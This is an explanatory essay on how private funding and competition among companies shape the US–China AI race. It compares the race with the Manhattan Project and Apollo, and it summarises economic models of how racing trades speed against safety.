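# How Private AI Companies Change National AI Competition

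## State-led technology races and the AI race compared

Current artificial intelligence (AI) is built on large models, which are programs that developers train on vast amounts of text, images and code until they can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A frontier developer is a company or laboratory that trains models at or near the most capable level of the time. In late 2026 the frontier developers are companies with investors and customers, but governments treat their products as a measure of national power. Governments also try to make their own country the leader in AI for economic, military or political advantage. This effort is national AI competition, or "the race", and its two main contestants are the United States and China.

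The role of private companies makes the AI race unusual among technology races. People often compare it to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, or to the race to the Moon. Both were state-led, meaning that governments paid for the work, set its goals and owned the result. It helps to ask, for each race, who paid, who made the decisions, who owned the result and who could have stopped the work.

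### The bomb and the Moon

In 1939 scientists began to warn that Germany might be building an atomic weapon. President Franklin Roosevelt tentatively approved an American bomb in January 1942 and gave final approval that December, and the Army Corps of Engineers took charge of the work. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine 2009), a comparison written for the US Congress, puts the cost at $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, or about $22 billion in 2008 dollars. An early estimate for the years to 1944 had been about $148 million. In its peak year the project took 0.4% of American GDP. All of this was public money, but Congress exercised little oversight. The Secretary of War discouraged members who asked questions, and in February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department effectively unlimited funding for the project while knowing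 almost nothing about it.

The race was state-led even though private companies did much of the building. The clearest example is DuPont, a maker of chemicals and explosives, whose role the US Energy Department describes in OSTI's *DuPont Company*. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted the company to design, build and operate the plutonium works. DuPont's engineers spent a week reviewing the science and thought regular production by 1945 was unlikely. The company took the job anyway. It accepted only its costs plus a one-dollar fee because its leaders feared being accused of profiting from war, as they had been after the First World War. The government received every patent and covered any losses. DuPont insisted on full control of the engineering and got it, but it had no say over whether to build a bomb or what it would be used for. Within weeks of the war's end,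 DuPont asked Groves to find a replacement. It left in 1946 despite pleas from the Secretary of War, and the government kept the plants and patents.

The Moon race was similar, but public. The United States set up its space agency, NASA, in response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik, and Congress agreed to fund the Apollo programme in 1961, after the Soviet Union had put the first human into space. Stine puts the total cost at $19.4 billion, or $98 billion in 2008 dollars, with spending again peaking at 0.4% of GDP. Outsiders also did most of this work. According to the encyclopedia entry *Budget of NASA*, the agency had more than 34,000 employees at the peak and 375,000 contractors from industry and academia. NASA's budget peaked in fiscal year 1966, three years before the first Moon landing, and then fell. The last crew landed on the Moon in December 1972. Elected officials were able to start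 and end the programme because they controlled its funding.

Two features made these projects manageable, on Stine's account. Each had a concrete goal (a working bomb, a man on the Moon and safely back), and in each the government was the main user of the technology. American energy research after the oil embargo of 1973 had neither. It cost $118 billion over 35 years, its goals were several and sometimes in conflict, and its products had to succeed in a market. AI looks more like energy than like the bomb on both counts. There is no agreed finishing line, and most of the buyers are businesses and ordinary people. (The bomb and Apollo are also two American successes, which makes them a flattering sample of what states do when they race.)

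### The same questions in late 2026

Most AI funding is private. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, contrasts roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025 with more than $109 billion of private American investment in 2024. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, describes AI as unlike other military technologies because commercial industry funds most of it, with civilian uses in mind.

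Whoever funds a technology tends to control its development and own the result. In AI, managers at each company choose what to train and when to release it, and the company owns the model. Companies also own most of the compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Ownership gives a company less control over an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are published, because anyone with the hardware can run and alter it.

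The hardest question about the AI race is who can stop it. A company can shelve its own model, but its rivals will keep developing theirs. Governments can legislate only within their own jurisdictions, and so far they have done so lightly. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most efforts to manage AI's risks remained voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were beginning to turn some practices into law. The Chinese government has more freedom to restrain its companies than the American government does. Its 2020 regulatory campaign against Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, showed every Chinese technology company how much power the state has over them.

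| | Manhattan Project | Apollo programme | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | US government | US government | Mostly investors and customers |
| Who decides? | President and Army | President, Congress and NASA | Each company, with its government pressing from outside |
| Who owns the result? | US government, patents included | US government | The companies; anyone can run an open-weight model |
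| Who can stop it? | The president | President or Congress, by ending the funding | Each company for its own work; each government within its own reach |

### The companies

Nine companies come up again and again. In the United States:

- OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it.
- Anthropic makes the Claude models.
- Google makes the Gemini models, through its laboratory Google DeepMind.
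- Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, trains models of its own.
- xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the Grok models.

In China:

- DeepSeek, which began as a side project at a hedge fund, shook American technology shares in early 2025.
- Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models, including Kimi K3 of July 2026.
- Z.ai, founded by researchers from Tsinghua University, makes the GLM models.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, makes the Qwen models.

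In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) describes the American frontier as a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while dozens of Chinese companies produce competitive models. One of them, the food-delivery company Meituan, released a model in June 2026 that it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. With so many companies, China would stay in the race even if one or two failed. Chinese companies compete as hard with one another as with American ones, and the American companies are also rivals, so the idea of two national teams doesn't fit either country very well.

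### How far ahead is the United States?

Wang (2026), in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts American laboratories six to nine months ahead in models and US compute at about seven times China's. More formal measurements of the models show similar gaps. Epoch AI finds that every frontier model since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, as reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, from June 2026, matched the overall performance of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

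Other sources report almost no gap between the US and China. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 called the gap "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model 2.7% ahead in March. In October, the state newspaper's article *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference at around 3%.

These figures conflict less than they seem to, because the percentages measure differences in scores and the months measure differences in time. A model half a year behind can score the same as the leader on an easy test, as CAISI's own results show. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview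 scored 80.1%. Anyone who looked only at the science questions would conclude that China had caught up. Developers' own claims need similar care. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found that it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

The size of the gap also depends on the skill tested. On cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched a model only four months older. Moonshot's Kimi K3 then did better than GLM-5.2, but UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) still found it far behind the American leaders. In 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never produced an exploit that let the attacker run arbitrary code on the target, which was the most serious outcome on the test. The leading models did so in 20 of the 41 on average. A model can therefore be only a few months behind in general ability and still lack a particular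 skill altogether.

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01, explains that the measured gap between the two countries also depends on how it is counted, because progress reaches the public one release at a time. Suppose an American model scores 100 in January, its successor scores 110 in May, and a Chinese model scores 105 in September. The Chinese developer is eight months behind if the count starts from the model it has overtaken, but four months behind if it starts from the model it has yet to reach. The analyst prefers to fit a smooth line through each country's releases and compare the lines, which gives a gap of about six months in this example.

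Estimates of compute vary because they count different things:

- By where the chips have ended up since 2022, the United States has 72% and China about 10%, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. That is Wang's ratio of seven to one.
- By ownership, Chinese companies held just over 5% at the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates.
- An older count of chip clusters, from May 2025, gave the United States about three-quarters and China 15%, again according to Epoch AI.

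None of these includes the compute that Chinese developers rent abroad, and smuggling adds more uncertainty. American export controls require a government licence before the best AI chips can go to foreign countries or persons. Epoch AI estimates that the chips smuggled into China through 2025 were equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million of Nvidia's H100s. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total AI compute.

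On balance, Wang's numbers seem a fair summary. The compute gap is the wider of the two, and Wang thinks it is still growing.

### Three things called "the race"

All of those measurements concern the most capable model. People who expect AI to surpass human intelligence in all fields consider the race to build that model the most important, because whoever reaches that level first might gain an enormous advantage. Many leaders of American laboratories think that larger models and more compute will continue to bring steady gains. If they are right, Segal writes, a system that surpasses human intelligence could arrive within three to five years, though other researchers doubt this.

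Countries also compete to put AI to work across their economies. According to Gul, American companies are making long-shot attempts at human-level general intelligence, while China focuses more on practical applications. DW describes Chinese developers as favouring open models built on "good enough" technology. A country can do well at adoption without having the best model, but it needs electricity and a willing public. By Wang's figures, China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, compared with about 200 in the United States. In a Stanford survey, 84% of Chinese respondents were optimistic about AI, more than double the American share. But Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, though revenue understates the use of models that people can download for free.

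An army gains nothing from a model that it cannot buy or does not know how to use, so a seven-month lead in models could easily disappear or double before the models enter military service. Bowne judged in 2023 that the US Department of Defense lagged far behind the commercial sector in adopting AI, and mainly blamed its contracting rules. Companies still found the department an attractive customer. China has a policy of military-civil fusion, which aims to move technologies such as AI quickly from civilian developers to the armed forces.

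So a country can be ahead in one of these contests and behind in another, and a claim that somebody is "winning" means little unless the speaker says which one.

### Where company and government part ways

A frontier developer wants revenue and market share, and often has a mission, such as building general intelligence safely. Its government wants national advantage. These goals overlap considerably, since both want the best model, plentiful electricity and the best engineers. Commercial success also strengthens the national lead. American laboratories, for example, use their revenue to hire researchers from around the world, including China.

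A sale to a foreign customer earns a company income, but its government may see the sale as a loss of advantage. Chinese laboratories want Nvidia's chips, while Beijing wants them to buy Chinese ones. Gul recounts that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, released a video generator good enough to alarm Hollywood, then paused the worldwide launch after film studios threatened to sue. Going ahead might have served national prestige, but ByteDance had a business to protect.

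A company's mission can also conflict with what its government wants. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk while American forces were using Claude in operations in Iran. Segal reads the move as an apparent attempt to punish Anthropic and intimidate other technology firms. DuPont also had reservations about its government's project, but the government paid all the bills and kept everything DuPont built. Anthropic has other customers and owns its models, so it could refuse and stay in business, although the Pentagon did its best to make refusing more damaging.

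## How private money sets the pace

The private money that let Anthropic refuse the Pentagon also strongly affects the pace of the AI race. Gertz and Kilcrease (2026) point out in *Who Will Make Money on AI?* that private companies entered civilian nuclear power about a decade after the bomb. In AI, they have led from early on, while people are still learning what the technology can do and what can go wrong.

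### The investment loop

The money goes round in a loop:

1. Investors expect AI to earn a great deal in the future, so they provide capital.
2. Companies spend the capital on compute.
3. More compute produces better models.
4. Better models bring in more revenue.
5. The revenue, and the hope of more, attracts new capital.

Anthropic is the easiest company to trace through the loop because it had to disclose its finances when it filed to go public in October 2026.

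Anthropic's shares went on sale in November at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes CNBC figures that put third-quarter revenue at roughly $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion. Buyers therefore paid about 22 times annual revenue, which makes little sense unless they expect revenue to multiply. The offering raised $93.5 billion, and seven chip and cloud companies, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of shares (Anthropic, 2026).

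The second step is expensive. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a data-centre campus drawing one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs about $41 billion. Chips and other computing equipment make up about two-thirds of the cost of a typical training campus. Anthropic rents much of its compute. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion of future compute and infrastructure leases in the company's S-1 filing, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts its total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion.

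The companies that own the data centres are spending on the same scale. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft put more than $210 billion into capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. With Oracle included, Van Nieuwerburgh puts the total at $97 billion in 2020, more than $400 billion in 2025 and over $800 billion in 2026. Because so much of this money goes to equipment, the totals are also a rough guide to growth in chip sales. They overstate that growth because prices have also risen, particularly for memory chips, as Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*.

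More compute lets a developer train larger models for longer, run more experiments and serve more customers. It is harder to predict how much the models will improve than how many chips a billion dollars will buy, and the step from compute to better models is probably the weakest link in the loop. Anthropic is betting heavily on that step. Mowshowitz reads the company's filing to mean that its core business plan is to use AI to speed up the development of better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the whole American economy as increasingly built around one path, which needs advanced chips, enormous data centres and models that keep improving with size.

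So far the models earn money. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) also reports a net loss of $80.7 billion. According to the reporting Tsai quotes, $72.4 billion of that loss was an accounting adjustment that followed from the company's rising value, and the operating loss was only $693 million. Revenue grew by 45% in the three months of the third quarter, and Mowshowitz counts this as a slowdown, which suggests how much growth investors have come to expect.

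Much of the expected demand has yet to arrive. Carollo and colleagues found that most American firms used AI lightly or not at all, and that its effect on national productivity still looked small.

Commitments to buy compute make slowing down difficult. By Mowshowitz's figures, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed, and the November share sales brought in about $118 billion more before fees, for a total of about $249 billion. If the compute commitments come to $800 billion, about $550 billion still has to come from future revenue or new investors. A company in that position needs to keep growing to pay for the compute it has already promised to buy.

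Some of the new investors are also suppliers. Nvidia sells the chips that developers use to train their models and now owns part of Anthropic, so some of the money it invests may come back as orders. Gertz and Kilcrease warn that such "circular financing" may leave AI in fewer hands. It also makes demand harder for outsiders to judge, because a supplier's sales depend partly on its own investments. Google profits from Anthropic's growth and also competes with it.

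### Compared with the bomb and the Moon

The five American companies in Van Nieuwerburgh's total will spend a little over $800 billion on capital projects in 2026, equal to about 2.5% of the roughly $32 trillion the US economy produces in a year.

$800 billion ÷ $32,000 billion = 2.5% of GDP

The Manhattan Project and Apollo each took 0.4% of GDP in their peak years, by Stine's figures.

2.5% ÷ 0.4% ≈ 6

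Five companies are spending about six times as large a share of the economy as either programme did at its height. That peak share, 0.4%, would be $128 billion in today's economy, and in the third quarter Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent that much in under two months.

The comparison is rough. The companies' totals include spending that has little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and some data centres outside the United States, but they leave out xAI and many smaller builders. The government figures cover wages and running costs as well as construction, so a like-for-like comparison would probably show a wider gap.

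Van Nieuwerburgh also projects that the data centres developers plan would need about $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032. That is nearly $1.3 trillion a year, or an average of 3.6% of GDP. It would exceed every earlier American infrastructure boom, including those whose peaks Parekh (2026) charts in *AI*.

| Investment | Share of US GDP | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 0.4% | Peak year |
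| Apollo programme | 0.4% | Peak year |
| Electrification (Parekh) | 0.5% | Peak |
| Internet and telecoms (Parekh) | 1.1% | Peak |
| Railroads (Parekh) | 2.2% | Peak |
| Capital spending by five AI and cloud companies | 2.5% | 2026 |
| Projected AI build-out (Van Nieuwerburgh) | 3.6% | Average, 2025–2032 |

### A budget that no legislature votes on

No legislature can cut AI's budget as Congress cut NASA's, because most of the money is private. Governments can still slow construction through taxes, permits and the supply of electricity. *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓* (정, 2026) cites a count of at least 47 large American data-centre projects in 2026 that were delayed, collapsed or failed to win approval, because of problems with power and permits as well as funding. But a refused permit stops only one project, and the company can apply to build in another county.

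A national government also has an economic reason to let the spending continue. CSIS notes that without data centres, American growth in the first half of 2025 would have been 0.1%. That figure overstates how much the economy depends on construction, because most of the equipment is imported, and imports add nothing to GDP. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, ran the build-out through the Federal Reserve's economic model and found that on its own it had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Including the accompanying stock-market boom doubled the effect to 0.6%. Furman stresses that this is one model, but the result implies that a government worried about growth has more to fear from falling AI shares than from a halt in construction. Gertz and Kilcrease also worry that an AI company could become too big to fail, which would make it hard for the government to impose anything on it.

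### The sell-off of autumn 2026

If private money sets the pace, the race should slow when investors lose confidence. Investors lost some confidence in the autumn of 2026.

Lenders pulled back first. Parekh reports that companies worldwide issued $113 billion of AI-related debt in June and $23 billion in September. In October, according to 정, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI data centres, fell 23.6% in a week, and some of its bonds traded at distressed prices. Two similar companies postponed plans to list their shares. Euronews' *Anthropic's record IPO lands as Nvidia suffers worst run since 2008* (2026) reported that by mid-November Nvidia's shares were heading for their seventh weekly fall in a row.

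OpenAI also struggled to raise money in the autumn, according to a Financial Times account relayed in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026). In September the company wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It later lowered its target to as much as $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and had secured about $11 billion by early December. It also moved its stock-market listing to 2027. One financial adviser said that no wealthy client had shown interest.

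Anthropic priced its very large initial public offering above the expected range, but well below the $2 trillion valuation initially hoped for. The shares rose 17% on their first day, while American stock indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). They fell 8.5% the next day (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO*), but were still about 7% above the offer price.

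The four largest spenders hardly changed their plans. In July they expected to spend $720–745 billion over the year, and by Fitzgerald's count of 30 October the range was $720–740 billion. Microsoft had cut its plan by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

The sell-off made financing more expensive and harder to get for some companies, especially those that depend on borrowing, but had little effect on the richest. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the spending plans date from before the worst of November's falls, and companies had ordered most of the year's equipment long before. Data centres take years to build, so a loan that a bank refused in September 2026 might not affect anybody's models until 2028. Financing problems could still reach the frontier developers through their suppliers. 정 reports that Anthropic may be able to cancel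 a $45 billion contract with the British company Nscale if Nscale can't finance its West Virginia site or misses the delivery date. Cancelling would protect Anthropic's money but leave it short of compute. The largest companies are also less protected than they were. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that in 2026, for the first time, the five biggest spenders' capital spending will exceed the cash their businesses generate, and they would have to cover the difference from reserves, lenders or investors.

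Even a severe crash would slow AI development only while investors doubted that AI would be profitable, and those doubts have no particular connection with how dangerous the models are.

### Money from abroad

A national champion can have foreign investors. OpenAI turned to the United Arab Emirates in its difficult autumn round, which Emirati investors and the American firm Coatue were reported to be leading (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*). One of the expected investors was MGX, a fund backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, according to 金融界's *万亿美元估值遭质疑！OpenAI选择推迟上市，并缩减融资规模* (2026). Gulf states also want data centres on their own soil, but a share in OpenAI gives them a stake in the American side of the race wherever the chips are located. A foreign government can therefore help fund an American developer's continued progress when American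 investors hesitate.

Private money also moves between the United States and China, despite their rivalry. CSIS counts 286 Chinese companies listed on American stock exchanges. One is Alibaba, so an American pension fund can own shares in the company that develops the Qwen models.

### Who controls the companies

Owning shares in a frontier developer may bring very little say over it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) divides the votes in an unusual way:

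- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board.
- A single special share, which the seven co-founders hold through a joint company, carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors.
- Ordinary shareholders get one vote per share, from what is left.
- Business partners such as Nvidia and Google mostly hold shares with no vote.

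Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic in practice for as long as enough of them stay, because together with the employees they can overrule the trust. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh profit against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Outside shareholders therefore can't vote to speed the company up or slow it down, and neither can a government.

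That leaves a few founders and trustees with a decision that belonged to presidents in the case of the atomic bomb. Their freedom is limited, though, because they control the votes but still need investors' money to pay for compute. If investors stopped buying new shares, the founders would still be in charge, but their company would have to meet several hundred billion dollars of commitments without that money.

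### Chinese developers' money

Chinese developers have much less money. Alibaba can pay for Qwen from its other businesses, and DeepSeek started with a hedge fund behind it. Others raise smaller sums than American developers do, either from investors, including state funds, or by listing shares. CSIS reports that 114 companies went public in Hong Kong in 2025 and raised a total of $37 billion, about two-fifths of what Anthropic's offering raised in November. Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and the electronics maker Xiaomi were together worth $1.22 trillion in January 2026, less than Anthropic alone was worth at its listing. CSIS argues that one reason for the gap is that Chinese subsidies tend to go to whole industries, which draws in many competitors and keeps profits low. Chinese companies also earn far less revenue from AI. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* gives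 a forecast of $957 billion in capital spending in 2026 by nine companies, the five American ones plus ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. Subtracting Van Nieuwerburgh's American figure of $800 billion leaves at most about $157 billion for the four Chinese companies, a fifth of the American total. But Chinese developers have less to lose if Wall Street investors lose confidence in AI, and a long slump in American AI shares could shrink the US lead in compute without any action by either government.

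## How competition between companies affects speed and caution

Private money lets an AI developer move quickly, and competition gives it a reason to. A company's racing incentive is what it gains by moving faster than it would if it had no rivals, or if the same limit applied to every company. Economists have long asked how large this incentive is and whether it makes companies careless.

Many experts think competition can make AI developers less cautious. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). "Competitive dynamics", meaning that developers or states release unsafe systems because they are in a race, tied for first place in expected severity. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, though the threshold for a catastrophe was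 fairly low, at $100 billion in losses. They thought practical precautions would reduce that chance to 10% or less. These opinions don't explain how a race would produce the danger, but several mathematical models do.

### Patent races

The oldest of these models, from Loury's *Market Structure And Innovation* (1979), is about companies competing for a patent, not about AI. Each company decides how much to spend on research. The more it spends, the more likely it is to make the discovery at any given moment, and the first company to make it takes the whole prize. A company's chance of winning is therefore its share of the industry's total effort.

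If each company succeeds at a rate of 10% a year, the discovery takes five years on average with two companies and two and a half with four. Each company may spend less when it has more rivals, because its odds are worse, but the total effort usually still grows and the discovery comes sooner.

Competition can also make companies move too fast. A company that spends another million dollars counts the whole increase in its chance of winning as a gain, even though much of it comes from reducing its rivals' chances. Everyone else benefits from having the invention earlier but hardly cares which company makes it. In an ordinary patent race, the harm is mostly wasted money.

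### When haste is dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) applies similar reasoning to a technology that can harm everyone. In its model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

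A team that builds a working AI gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster gives every team 0. If another team builds a working AI, each losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. Teams don't mind who wins when *e* = 0, and they consider losing as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

The maximum capability, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. A team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions. If capabilities range up to 10, that point seldom decides the race. If they range only up to 0.1, it nearly always does, and the teams take almost no precautions.

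Take the simplest case, in which no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team also adds ε of risk to the 1/*n* of races that it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at:

*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

Safety can't exceed 1, so the teams take full precautions whenever the formula gives 1 or more. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Halving the enmity raises safety to 1 and lowers the chance of disaster to zero. With full enmity, doubling the number of teams to four halves safety to 0.25, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by being reckless.

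Armstrong and colleagues then let the teams learn more. For full enmity and μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More knowledge makes the race more dangerous here. A team that discovers it is weak has little chance of winning safely, so it gambles. Two teams that discover they are level both cut corners to get ahead. Teams that don't know where they stand have neither reason to take risks. The last two rows can swap places when enmity is low, but ignorance is always at least as safe as the alternatives.

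Adding teams usually increases the danger too. The exception is when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, because then only weak teams gamble, and a weak team seldom beats many rivals.

Real developers have partial information about their rivals, since they can read one another's published test scores but can't see unreleased systems. The teams in this model choose once and never respond to each other, whereas real companies can watch a rival and slow down if it does. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that when companies can respond, hidden capabilities make mutual restraint harder to sustain. It would therefore be rash to conclude from this model that developers should hide more.

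### Dividing the same resources among more companies

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at or above human level. Each company has limited resources to divide between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more companies, each company puts a larger share into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to lead to catastrophe.

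They also find that a company can expect to benefit from reaching AGI only if the number of companies is below a critical level. Above that level, reaching AGI does a company more harm than good on average, yet the companies keep racing. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a starker version of this argument. If a catastrophe harms every player equally no matter who causes it, that harm doesn't affect any player's decision to race, however large it is.

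More resources per company always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on whether the number of companies is above or below the critical number. When there are few companies, extra resources make AGI safer because each company can put more into safety as well as speed. When there are many, extra resources make the outcome more dangerous. A government that restricts compute to make AI safer could therefore make it more dangerous in a market with only a few developers.

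Based on the model, one worry about China is that splitting its smaller supply of compute among dozens of developers would push each of them towards speed. But most of them are also further from AGI, and the model can't be used to determine which difference matters more.

### The price of a month's delay

None of these results gives a speed in months. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, attempts one. Gan's model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering work in AI research and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Research accelerates along the way because better models help to build their successors. The model uses seven quantities:

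- **Research share** is the percentage of a company's compute that goes into making models more capable. At full speed it is 50%. Safety research gets 5% and customers get the rest.
- **Hazard** is the rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has happened yet. A hazard of 1% a month for a year adds up to 0.12, which means about an 11% chance of catastrophe.
- ***V*, the value of a month,** is the amount of hazard that companies avoid by slowing research enough to finish one month later. If *V* is 1%, an extra month lowers the total hazard by 0.01.
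- ***r*, the discount rate,** is the cost of waiting for the profits. Gan sets it at 0.25% a month, or 3% a year.
- ***N*** is the number of companies.
- **κ, the contest sensitivity,** measures how much a head start improves a company's odds of winning the commercial prize. At Gan's value of 0.075, a one-year lead multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.
- **π, the prize share,** is the part of the industry's final value that goes only to the winner. Gan assumes that it is half.

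A month's delay is valuable because safety research continues during it. In the baseline, one year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage to 36% of what it would have been. But a delay also means another month of exposure to any dangerous models that already exist. *V*, the net of these two effects, is positive in the baseline and grows with the research share, so an extra month is most valuable when companies are moving fastest.

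Now consider a company that could finish a month earlier. It would save *r* in waiting costs and improve its chance at the prize, which together are worth *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*. It would also add to the danger. A catastrophe anywhere destroys the value of every company, but the company counts only the loss to itself, which is *V*/*N*. The part that falls on others, and that it leaves out of its choice, is the hazard externality. The company stops speeding up where the gain equals the loss it counts. Multiplying both sides by *N* gives:

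*V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

Under a common rule, meaning a limit that binds every developer equally, the calculation is much simpler. All the companies finish together, so nobody's odds of winning change, and together they bear all of the hazard. Their joint value is greatest where:

*V* = *r*

With three companies and Gan's baseline values, the two conditions become:

Racing: 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.75% + 7.5% ≈ 8.3% a month

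Common rule: 0.25% a month

A racing company accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the hazard by at least 8.3%, about 33 times the 0.25% that the companies would require if they decided together. Of that 8.3%, waiting costs account for 0.25 points, the company's disregard for the hazard it imposes on others for 0.5 points, and competition for the prize for 7.5 points.

The table gives the speeds and dangers that follow.

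| Situation | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four companies racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three companies, speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

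The first row is an input to the model. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose κ so that three companies would race at that speed. The model is therefore not evidence that companies will race this fast. It shows how much slower they would go under a common rule if they would otherwise race at that speed.

The 0.06% figure is also hard to take literally. It comes from a scenario that amounts to a pause in research, and the takeoff ends after 69 months only because Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months throughout. The version with a 12-month limit seems closer to something a government might try, and it leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

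In this baseline, a racing company would accept a month's delay only if it reduced the hazard by at least 5.0% when there are two companies, 8.3% when there are three and 10.6% when there are four. With four companies, each already puts everything except the fixed 5% for safety into research, so a fifth can't make them go faster. These results depend on how Gan divides the danger. In the baseline, adding a company doesn't increase the industry's total hazard if every company keeps the same research share. If each company instead adds its own danger, each may do less research as the number of companies grows, but the total danger still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five companies.

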